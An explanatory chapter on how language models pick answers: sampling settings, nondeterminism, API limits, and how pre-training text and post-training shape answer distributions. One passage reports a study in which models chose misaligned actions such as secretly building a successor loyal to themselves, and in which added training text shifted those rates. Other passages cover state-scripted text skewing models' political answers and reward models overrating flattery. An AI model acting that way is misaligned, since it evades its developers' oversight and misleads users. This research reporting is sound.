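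### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

Temperature changes how likely each token is but never rules one out if it is set above zero. Other settings remove the least likely tokens and share their probability among the rest. They are mainly meant to keep nonsense out of the text, but they can also remove a sensible but less likely answer.

Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, the $k$ most probable. With $k$ = 2, the program keeps *Middlemarch* and *Ulysses* and discards *Beloved*. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.90, which gives 67 and 33 per cent. Top-k with $k$ = 1 is greedy decoding.

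Keeping a fixed number of tokens, such as 50, lets in 49 bad ones when only one continuation makes sense, and throws out most of the good ones when hundreds do. Ari Holtzman, Yejin Choi and colleagues proposed top-p in 2019 as a more flexible rule. The program sorts the tokens from most to least probable and keeps the smallest group whose total probability reaches the threshold $p$. With $p$ = 0.85, *Middlemarch* alone falls short at 0.60, but adding *Ulysses* brings the total to 0.90, so the program keeps those two and excludes *Beloved* again. With $p$ = 0.95 it keeps all three, and with $p$ = 0.5 it keeps only *Middlemarch*.

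Min-p, the method that the original Artificial Hivemind study tried, keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's probability. With a fraction of 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12, so min-p excludes *Beloved*, which has a probability of 0.10. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold is 0.06, so min-p keeps *Beloved*.

Whenever a cut-off removes *Beloved*, its probability falls from 10 per cent to exactly zero. An answer with a 10 per cent probability would almost certainly appear within 50 runs of ordinary sampling, but once removed it would not appear in a million. Someone who counts answers from a product with an unknown cut-off therefore can't tell whether the model could never have given a missing answer or the sampling program removed it.

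The cut applies to tokens, so the wording of an answer affects whether it can still be chosen. Suppose that replies in favour of *Beloved* can begin with any of ten tokens, each with a probability of 1 per cent, and that the most likely first token has a probability of 60 per cent. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 removes every token below 3 per cent (0.05 × 60), including all ten that lead to *Beloved*. *Beloved* would have remained a possible answer if a single token had held the full 10 per cent.

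The order in which a program applies temperature and min-p also matters. Software differs on this, so two researchers could report identical settings and get different sets of possible answers. With a temperature of 2 and a min-p fraction of 0.2, applying the temperature first makes the split 47/33/19 and the threshold about 9 per cent, so all three novels stay. Applying min-p first removes *Beloved*, and the temperature then makes the split between the other two 59/41.

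Many users have a cut-off they did not choose. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, the company lowered the default top-p for all models in its developer service from 0.999 to 0.99 in May 2025, to improve answers and reduce errors when models use tools. This small change adds up because the cut-off applies at every step. Removing the least likely tokens, with a combined probability of 1 per cent, prevents at least one stray token in about 63 per cent of 100-token replies, compared with about 10 per cent when the combined probability is 0.1 per cent. An opinion that the model can only begin with a very rare token would no longer appear at the default settings.

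The same notes show that until February 2025, Anthropic's website for testing prompts defaulted to a temperature of 0 for new prompts, while its programming interface defaulted to 1. A developer could test a question about novels on the website, see hardly any variation, and then find much more in the finished product.

### When a higher temperature adds little

A high temperature adds variety only if the logit of the model's second choice is close enough to that of its first. Suppose the logit for *Middlemarch* is 14 higher than the logit for the next title. Logits are on a natural-logarithm scale, so at a temperature of 1 the odds in favour of *Middlemarch* are $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million to one. Raising the temperature to 2 halves the gap to 7 and lowers the odds to $e^7$, or about 1,100 to one. Even then, 50 runs would have only about a 4 per cent chance of producing the second title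 at least once.

Getting the odds down to 10 to 1 would take a temperature of about 6. But the program can't raise the temperature for good novels only. At 6, a token that trails the leader by 20 nats has odds of just 28 to one against it, and a vocabulary may contain tens of thousands of such tokens. The text would fall apart long before *Ulysses* got a fair hearing. (Post-training can create gaps this large, as a later section explains.)

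The album question already hinted at this limit, since 300 runs at the highest temperature tested produced only two albums. Published experiments have run into it too. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, studied judgements of ability using 60 sentences about people doing things that take some skill, such as baking a cake. Half the sentences included the word "even" and half included "only". "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is not much of a baker, while "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests he is a good one. They asked for a rating of the person's ability from 1 to 5.

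The researchers collected ratings from 108 people and from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The model rated every sentence 20 times at a temperature of 1 under each of four layouts of the rating scale, for 4,800 ratings in total. People's ratings averaged 2.07 for the "even" sentences and 4.31 for the "only" sentences, while the model's averaged 1.41 and 5.00. All 2,400 of the model's "only" ratings were the maximum score, which suggests that the probability of any other score averaged no more than about 1 in 800.

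Brousse and Radpour then varied the temperature from 0 to 2 for some of the sentences, again with 20 samples for each combination of sentence, layout and temperature. The ratings remained highly stable. Raising the temperature did not make the model vary the way people do.

Twenty samples can easily miss a rating that the model gives only 1 or 2 per cent of the time, so the sweep cannot rule out small changes. It also covered one model and a task with only five possible answers. Still, its results fit the arithmetic above, in which a rating that has almost all the probability stays far ahead at a temperature of 2. The researchers conclude that variation between runs is noise around one fixed judgement, whereas variation between people reflects real differences in interpretation. This explanation fits their "only" sentences well, but it fits less well when a model divides its answers 60/30/10,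 because no single judgement accounts for such a split.

*Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) tested temperature on a task with far more possible answers. In a word-association test, people see a cue word and give the first words that come to mind. There is no correct response, but some responses are much more common than others. The study took 490 English cues from an existing collection with responses from about 100 people per cue, and gave each cue to three models 100 times at each of four temperatures. It compared only the first word of each response.

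They counted the different words given for each cue and measured how typical those words were of people. A word's typicality score is the share of people who gave it, expressed in standard deviations above or below the average for all the different words that people gave to the cue. A positive score means that the word was more common than average among people. The table gives the average number of different words per cue, with typicality in brackets. The figures for the 100 people were 38.4 and 1.67.

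| Model | $T$ = 0.3 | $T$ = 1 | $T$ = 1.5 | $T$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 (1.62) | 14.5 (1.50) | 24.6 (0.97) | 33.8 (0.63) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 (2.07) | 6.8 (1.81) | 16.5 (1.41) | 27.5 (1.00) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.1 (2.60) | 1.4 (2.56) | 1.8 (2.52) | 2.6 (2.47) |

The same change in temperature had very different effects on the three models. When the temperature was raised from 1 to 2, the number of different words Mistral gave rose from 14.5 to 33.8, close to the human figure, but Qwen's rose only from 1.4 to 2.6. For the cue "beach", people gave 30 different words, and 47 per cent of people said "sand". At a temperature of 1, Qwen said "sand" all 100 times. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this consistency to a top logit far above the others, and compare Qwen to a single typical person rather than a group.

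Mistral's extra variety did not make its answers much like those of a group of people either. As the temperature rose, a growing share of its words were ones that few or no people had given, so its typicality fell to well under half the human score. At a temperature of 2, it used 9,749 different words across all the cues, compared with 9,175 for people, even though it gave fewer words per cue. A person who hears "beach" and doesn't say "sand" usually has another association with beaches, but raising the temperature flattens the model's distribution, which also makes words that have little to do with the cue more likely.

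Neither a low nor a high temperature reproduced the human mixture, in which a few words are very common and many others are occasional. The researchers suggest that larger models are more uniform, but three models are too few to establish this. The models, all from 2023 or 2024, also came from different companies with different training, and the researchers ran the largest in a compressed form. The study gives stronger evidence that a temperature of 2 affects different models differently, because its effect depends on the logits it divides.

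### Why answers can vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply. In practice, commercial services often return different replies at temperature zero, and so do programs that researchers run on their own machines.

The variation starts with rounding. A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each calculation, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the result. For example, it calculates $(10^{20} + 0.1) - 10^{20}$ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but $(10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 0.1$ as 0.1. A model computes each logit from a very large number of additions, and doing them in a different order can shift the logit slightly.

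Horace He argues in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post for the AI company Thinking Machines, that the calculations a language model uses to produce text are repeatable as long as the graphics processor receives exactly the same work. Many engineers had blamed the chips for changing the order of calculations, because a graphics processor does thousands at once and the order in which they finish can vary. He disputes this explanation, pointing out that a graphics processor can multiply the same two tables of numbers a thousand times and get exactly the same result each time.

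To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software chooses the fastest way to split up its sums for each batch size, so a different size can change the order of additions, which slightly changes the rounding and therefore the logits. The other users' texts do not affect the calculation, but the size of the batch can, and the user cannot see or control it.

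He tested this by giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

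The result is good evidence for his explanation, since the variation disappeared when he removed the suspected cause. But he tested only one prompt and one model, on software he controlled, so the result doesn't rule out other causes in commercial services, such as an unannounced model update. The fix is also slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the best repeatable version.

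The 80 texts don't give 80 different accounts of Feynman's life. Even the first split was between two ways of giving the same birthplace, since Queens is part of New York City. But the replies can differ more after a split.

Tiny rounding differences can change a greedy answer only when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose the logit for *Middlemarch* is 0.001 higher than the logit for *Ulysses* when the server is quiet, and 0.001 lower when it is busy. Greedy decoding would switch from *Middlemarch* to *Ulysses* as traffic increased. At a temperature of 1, the same shift would lower *Middlemarch*'s share of the two novels' combined probability from about 50.02 to 49.98 per cent, which nobody would notice. How often each novel appears at temperature zero therefore depends on the server's traffic, and doesn't show how the model divides its probability between them.

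### Models that no longer accept the settings

For a long time, developers who used a model through a company's API could usually set its temperature, top-p and top-k. Several recent models no longer support these settings. The change mainly affects developers and researchers, since the Claude website and similar chat products don't usually show the settings.

Anthropic restricted these settings in stages. In August 2025 it stopped developers from setting temperature and top-p together on Claude Opus 4.1, and it applied the same restriction to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It began withdrawing the settings entirely with Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026. According to Anthropic's migration guide, that model and later Opus models, including Opus 5, return an error for any non-default value of temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic advises developers to guide the model through prompts instead,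 and notes that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs".

Anthropic's *Release notes* list the same restriction for Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Sonnet 5 in June, and warn of similar errors for Haiku 5.5 in October. Some older models are exceptions. A November 2026 entry mentions requests that set a temperature on Sonnet 4.6, so that model apparently still accepts one.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, instead tells its customers that Opus 4.7 ignores the three settings and that requests containing them still succeed. Both accounts can be true if OpenRouter removes the settings before forwarding the request. Anthropic's account matches what happened with Cursor, a code editor. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a thread on Cursor's forum, staff traced failed requests to a temperature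 setting that the editor was still sending to Opus 4.7 through Amazon's cloud service.

A researcher finds out at once if a service rejects the temperature setting, but not if the service ignores it without returning an error. In that case, temperature appears to have no effect in a sweep from 0 to 2, just as it would for a model with enormous logit gaps. A researcher can guard against this by including a prompt whose answers are known to spread out as the temperature rises.

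OpenAI had already restricted the settings on some models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on its developer forum, a user posted the error message they got after setting GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1. It listed 1 as the only supported value. On GPT-5.2, developers could set temperature and top-p only if they turned reasoning off, according to a reply in *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api*.

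OpenAI's current rule is similar. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that option, but GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's most capable model) and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so developers cannot adjust the temperature of those two.

The same instruction covers the options that report token probabilities. A researcher studying Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol therefore can't read the probabilities and has to estimate the answer distribution by counting replies at whatever settings OpenAI has chosen. The researcher also can't compare temperatures or look for one at which the shares would match a belief. Researchers can still run models with downloadable weights, such as the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models in the experiments above, at any temperature, because they can run the sampling program as well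 as the model.

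## How training text sets the weight of each answer

Temperature and cut-offs modify logits that the model has already calculated. The model learns to calculate logits mainly in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, when a program runs it on a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents. At each point in a document, the program compares the model's next-token probabilities with the token that comes next, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to calculate logits.

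### Why training teaches proportions

The program scores each prediction with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.6 costs 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. If token $i$ comes next in a fraction $p_i$ of similar passages, and the model gives it a probability of $q_i$, the average is

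$$H(p, q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

Suppose passages similar to "The greatest novel ever written is" continue with *Middlemarch* 60 per cent of the time, *Ulysses* 30 per cent and *Beloved* 10 per cent. The table shows the average loss for three possible predictions and how much each novel contributes to it.

| Predicted shares | *Middlemarch* | *Ulysses* | *Beloved* | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
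| 60/30/10 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Equal | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| 90/8/2 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 1.21 |

The 90/8/2 prediction puts the novels in the right order but has a higher average loss than treating them as equally likely. Its loss is a little lower when a passage continues with *Middlemarch* but much higher when a passage continues with one of the others. A prediction of 100 per cent for *Middlemarch* would have an infinite loss if even one passage continued with a different book.

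The lowest possible average loss here is 0.90 nats, which is the entropy of the 60/30/10 split. A prediction reaches this minimum only when the predicted shares equal the real ones.

After each passage, training pushes the logit of the actual token up in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other logit down in proportion to its own probability. If 60 per cent of passages name *Middlemarch* and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, its logit gets an upward push of 0.1 in those passages and a downward push of 0.9 in the other 40 per cent. The average push is 0.30 downwards, so the probability falls. At 0.6, the upward pushes (0.6 × 0.4) and the downward pushes (0.4 × 0.6) cancel out, so the probability settles there.

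Cross-entropy loss favours a model that gives each novel a probability equal to its share of the answers in the training text, including 10 per cent for *Beloved*. If training counted only whether a single guess was right, it would favour a model that always guessed *Middlemarch*. That model would be right 60 per cent of the time, while one that guessed each novel in proportion to its share would be right only 46 per cent of the time. Real models' probabilities match the shares only approximately, and post-training can then change those probabilities considerably.

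### Which passages count as similar

The exact words "The greatest novel ever written is" may appear only a few times in the training text, and a longer prompt may not appear at all. The model can still make a prediction because it uses the same parameters for every text, so training on a newspaper's list of great novels also changes what it predicts after a forum question about them. The weight of each answer therefore depends on how often it appears, relative to other answers, in training texts that resemble the prompt, and the model's parameters determine which texts count as similar.

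A title's probability as an answer depends on the contexts in which it appears, so simply counting its appearances would be misleading. "Beloved" is an ordinary adjective, and Ulysses is also the name of a mythical hero and an American president. Those uses add little to either novel's probability after a question about great fiction. A review that praises *Middlemarch* above all other novels can raise its probability even if the review never uses the phrase "greatest novel".

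A very small part of the training text can also strongly affect one answer. If only 1,000 documents in a billion discuss a question, those 1,000 may largely determine how the model answers it.

### Frequency in text and frequency among people

Even a model that matched the relevant text perfectly would not reflect the opinions of the population. The next table shows how the preferences of 100 imaginary readers end up represented in a training collection.

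| Novel | Readers who prefer it | Readers who write about it | Passages per writer | Copies of each passage | Passages in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Middlemarch* | 40 | 30 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| *Ulysses* | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| *Beloved* | 50 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Half of these readers prefer *Beloved*, but it accounts for only 10 per cent of the passages. The total variation distance between the readers' preferences and the text is 0.4. A model trained on this collection could reproduce its proportions exactly and still name the readers' favourite novel least often.

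Prolific writers cause part of this gap, since someone who posts about *Ulysses* every week adds far more text than someone who mentions a favourite novel once. Copying also widens the gap. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured copying in the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, by searching for long runs of words shared with newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government or with articles from an app that distributes officially approved content.

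They matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total, which was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the copied text had spread to other parts of the web. Developers often remove duplicate pages before training, but a program that looks for identical pages can miss a paragraph pasted into a longer page.

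Filtering also changes the proportions. Developers discard text that they consider poor or unsafe, and a filter that selects for polished prose might keep an essay about *Middlemarch* but remove a badly spelled forum post about *Beloved*. This can change which novel the model names, even if the filter has nothing to do with novels.

The mix of sources also varies by language. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media supply up to 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur, one of several languages with little text online. A few institutions can therefore influence the training text much more in one language than in another.

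Waight and colleagues looked for signs of this in commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated each pair of answers into a common language. Nine research assistants compared the answers without labels. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 per cent of the time. For other questions, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance.

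A wider comparison covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. In countries with less press freedom, the models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. The researchers say they repeated both comparisons with newer models. The pattern is consistent with an effect of training text, but other causes could contribute. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's region of origin affects its training text, the languages it supports and how its output is moderated, and that outsiders cannot easily separate these influences.

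Many opinions never reach the training text. People who find a famous novel merely pleasant have little reason to write about it, and people who live under censorship may keep their political opinions to themselves or have their posts deleted. Collecting more web pages would not recover these opinions, because they were never written down or have been deleted.

### Political text and political answers

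Politics has provided much of the evidence on training text and opinions. In an early experiment, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, took two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and trained them further on partisan text. They built six collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and three matching sets of posts from the discussion site Reddit. (The centrist Reddit set came from forums that were not about politics.)

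The researchers measured each model's views before and after with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements. It gives a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, which a separate program classified as agreement or disagreement. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to words such as "agree" and "disagree" in a gap.

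The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64.

Because the researchers changed the text themselves, the experiment is evidence that training text can shift a model's opinions. It also shows that the shift need not be proportional to the imbalance in the text. Feng and colleagues suspected that more text and longer training would make RoBERTa more extreme, but neither pushed its scores close to 10 or −10. The earlier training still affected the model's answers, and a partisan newspaper rarely says outright whether it agrees with a questionnaire statement. Both models are now very old and small, so current models are unlikely to shift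 by the same amounts.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared existing models with their training text. The latest version of the study covers OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three model families with public training data. The researchers used language models to classify a random sample of about 175,000 to 474,000 English documents from each of four pre-training collections.

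Most documents had no clear political leaning. In Dolma3, OLMo 3's main training collection, 3.84 per cent of documents leaned left and 2.17 per cent leaned right. Across the four collections, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in a test on news articles, so the true imbalance may be larger.

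The researchers then classified documents as supporting or opposing eight policies, including a larger welfare state, tighter limits on migration and stronger environmental protection. A collection's stance on each policy is

$$S_{\text{policy}} = \frac{\text{supporting} - \text{opposing}}{\text{supporting} + \text{opposing}}$$

In the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, 1,061 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 313 opposed it. The stance score is the difference between these counts divided by their total, (1,061 − 313) / 1,374, or 0.54. A score of 1 would mean that every document with a position supported the policy.

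The researchers measured the models' stances using 239 statements from European questionnaires that help voters choose a party. They worded each statement and its instructions in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers to each version at a temperature of 1, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. A model that agreed half the time would score about 0.

The researchers compared the two sets of stances with Pearson's $r$, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly. On average, $r$ was 0.88 across the model and data pairs, including OLMo's post-training stages. For pre-training text alone, it was 0.92 for the OLMo base model and Dolma3, 0.88 for Falcon2, and 0.66 for Pythia. Pythia's result was not statistically significant, which they attribute to the model's many invalid answers.

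These correlations are high, but each is based on only eight policies, and the four collections closely resemble one another. The stances in the Pile and in RefinedWeb, Falcon2's collection, have a correlation of 0.997. Falcon2's stances must therefore correlate with the Pile's at between about 0.84 and 0.91, even though its developers did not train it on the Pile. A high $r$ can show that a model's stances resemble those in web text in general without showing that its own collection caused the resemblance.

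The correlations also don't show whether models reproduce the proportions in the text. If a model turned every modest majority in the text into a much larger majority in its answers, $r$ could still be close to 1. Ceron and colleagues describe their results as "associative rather than causal", and say the results don't show that changing the data would change the models' answers by a corresponding amount.

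### What happens when researchers change the text

Waight and colleagues changed the data directly. They trained separate copies of Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included little Chinese text, on up to 64,000 extra Chinese-language documents. One copy received state-scripted news, another unscripted news from state-controlled media with the same mix of topics and dates, and a third random web text. They then gave all the copies the same kind of English-language post-training.

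The researchers compared each copy's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of the model without the extra documents. A copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The other two collections also made answers more favourable, but less so.

The original model's answer to "Is China an autocracy?" was yes. It changed to no after training on 64,000 scripted articles, but stayed yes after training on 64,000 random web documents. The unscripted news covered similar events, so the number of articles on a topic cannot explain the whole effect. The way the articles presented the topic must also have mattered.

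This experiment shows cause and effect, but the researchers added the documents after pre-training instead of mixing them in from the start. The same articles might have less influence on a commercial model that has already seen a lot of Chinese text. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they can't tell how closely their procedure matches how companies train their models.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters each to test whether training text about AI systems affects what a model writes when prompted to act as an AI assistant. They asked the models questions that described a situation and offered two actions, one that followed the developers' intentions and one that did not, such as secretly building a successor loyal to the model.

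The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained another model on the same text plus invented articles, stories and research papers about AI systems that behaved well in similar situations. These documents made up only about 1 per cent of the training text, but there were about 2,800 for each question. The share of harmful choices fell to 9 per cent. It also fell, from 40 to 6 per cent, on a second set of questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

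Adding a similar number of documents about badly behaved AI systems had a much smaller effect. The share of harmful choices rose from 45 to 51 per cent on the first set and stayed at 40 per cent on the second. Filtering out most discussion of AI, without adding any of the invented documents, lowered the share to 31 per cent on the first set and 22 per cent on the second.

| Training text | Harmful choices, first set | Harmful choices, second set |
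|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| With documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |
| With documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |

The number of added documents cannot explain why one kind had so much more effect than the other. The difference is hard to explain partly because a model choosing at random between two actions would pick the harmful one 50 per cent of the time. A score of 51 per cent could therefore reflect either an even mixture of the two tendencies or a weak grasp of the questions.

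### When the most frequent opinion wins

If a model matches the proportions of opinions in its training text, the most frequent opinion should get the largest share of its answers at a temperature of 1, and less common opinions should still appear. Greedy decoding would remove most of the less common ones.

The prediction is hard to test on web text because nobody knows exactly which passages affect an answer. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) avoided this difficulty by training small models on 5,000 artificial mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched these proportions exactly would give the correct solution 50 per cent of the probability.

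In one version of the experiment, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. The largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 48.8 per cent, or 49.3 per cent when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. The models did not tend to favour the truth, and frequency in the training text predicted the split well.

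The model also tended to favour the more common kind of solution when the numbers were unequal. In a related test, when 60 per cent of solutions followed the false rule, the model assigned the false solution a higher probability in 72 per cent of comparisons. When 80 per cent followed the false rule, this rose to 90 per cent.

Frequency predicted probability less well when each wrong solution contained a random error. Correct and wrong solutions were still equally common, but the same model gave the correct one 59.0 per cent of the probability. In a version with four such wrong solutions for every correct one, the correct solution made up 20 per cent of the text for each problem but got 36.1 per cent of the probability. Smaller models did not give the correct solution this extra probability in the main test.

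A likely reason is that correct solutions to different problems follow the same rules, so each one helps the model predict the others, whereas a random error in one problem doesn't help it predict the error in the next. Krestnikov's further tests support a role for predictability but do not establish the cause. The model also came to favor the correct solution over a different kind of consistent false rule, so consistency cannot be the full explanation.

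Opinions can form patterns too. If many people who admire *Middlemarch* also praise other long realist novels, a model might generalise from that wider taste and name *Middlemarch* more often than its share of the passages about great novels would predict. A book with as many admirers but no such pattern might come up less often. This is only an analogy to Krestnikov's findings, which came from problems with correct answers and models with at most about 3 billion parameters.

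In the political data, Pythia did not always favor the more common position. Documents in the Pile that opposed tighter limits on migration outnumbered those that supported them by 533 to 459, but Pythia leaned slightly towards supporting them. The majority against restrictive financial policy, which means cutting budgets and debt, was much larger, at 1,046 to 378, yet Pythia's position was between support and opposition. Pythia gave many invalid answers, so these exceptions are uncertain, but they are a reason not to predict a model's opinion on a single issue from a count of documents.

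## How training as an assistant narrows the range of answers

After pre-training, a model gives varied answers in roughly the proportions found in its training text. Post-training usually makes the model favor one or a few of those answers. Researchers often call this narrowing mode collapse, and it can happen even when nobody thinks the favored answers are better than the others.

Post-training combines two main methods. The model learns from example answers, and it learns from rewards.

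### Learning from example answers

Developers collect requests paired with suitable replies and train the model to predict the replies. This training uses the same cross-entropy loss as pre-training, so if the collection contained the question about the greatest novel many times with varied replies, the model would learn how often each one appeared.

A real collection is more likely to contain such a question once or not at all. If its only reply names *Middlemarch*, the loss is lowest when the model gives *Middlemarch* a probability of 100 per cent. If the question is missing, the model relies on patterns in the other examples, where a request nearly always gets one tidy answer. The examples also tend to vary less than web pages, because the people who write them follow shared guidelines and developers often reuse replies from an earlier assistant.

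### Learning from rewards

Reward-based tuning often starts with comparisons. The model writes two replies to the same request, and a person or another language model picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score. They usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

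$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards. If they are equal, raters split 50/50. If they differ by 0.2, 55 per cent of raters prefer the higher-scoring reply, and if they differ by 1, 73 per cent do.

Training then makes replies with high rewards more likely. With no other constraint, the model would drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, such as flattery or needless length. Developers therefore often add a penalty for leaving the starting model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of reply $y$, $\pi(y)$ is its new probability and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise

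$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible trade-off is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the top line over all replies. In words, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. To see why, solve this equation for $r(y)$ and put the result into the expression above. It becomes $\beta \ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term is fixed, so the total is highest when the divergence is zero, which means when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

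If three novels earn the same reward, the exponentials cancel and a 60/30/10 split between them stays the same. Rewards narrow the range of answers only when they differ, but a small difference can be enough. Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer a reply naming *Middlemarch* to one naming either of the other novels, and raters have no preference between those two. The table applies the formula to this invented case.

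| $\beta$ | *Middlemarch* | *Ulysses* | *Beloved* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 65% | 26% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 1% | 0.3% |

With a weak penalty, the model almost always gives the answer that a slight majority of raters preferred. It hardly ever names *Ulysses*, even though every rater who preferred that book contributed to the reward.

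The formula also explains why some logit gaps are too large for a higher temperature to close. Training adds the difference in reward between two one-token answers, divided by $\beta$, to the gap between their logits. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward difference of 1.4 adds 14 to the gap. Real training stops before it reaches the optimum, and some developers use a very small penalty or none, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

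### When raters prefer familiar text

The reward differences need not reflect quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters tend to prefer text that feels familiar and easy to read, a tendency they call typicality bias. They describe the reward as the true quality of a reply plus a bonus for being probable under the starting model:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$$

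The size of $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bias. If all the replies are equally good, putting this reward into the earlier formula gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

Training raises each of the model's original probabilities to a power above 1, then rescales them to sum to 1. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2, and three equally good novels with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% end up at 78%, 20% and 2%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect on one-token answers, but training changes the model itself, so the sharpening remains when a user samples at a temperature of 1.

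To estimate the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. Both replies in a pair answered the same request and had the same rating for correctness. The reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

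The resulting power depends on $\beta$. With $\alpha$ at 0.57, a $\beta$ of 0.57 gives a power of 2, while a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives 6.7, which would raise *Middlemarch* from 60 per cent to about 99. Neither figure describes a particular assistant. The estimate of $\alpha$ may partly reflect real differences in quality, because two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more probable. The estimate also comes from ratings of replies to general requests, which may be a poor guide to how raters react to different novels.

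The paper is named after its remedy, which is to ask the model for a distribution of answers instead of one. For example, a user might ask for five candidates for the greatest novel, with a probability for each, then draw one of them. Zhang and colleagues reason that the most typical reply to a request for one novel is a single famous title, while for a distribution it is a spread of titles, which may be close to what the model learned in pre-training. In creative writing, they found that this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests.

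### Narrowing without rewards

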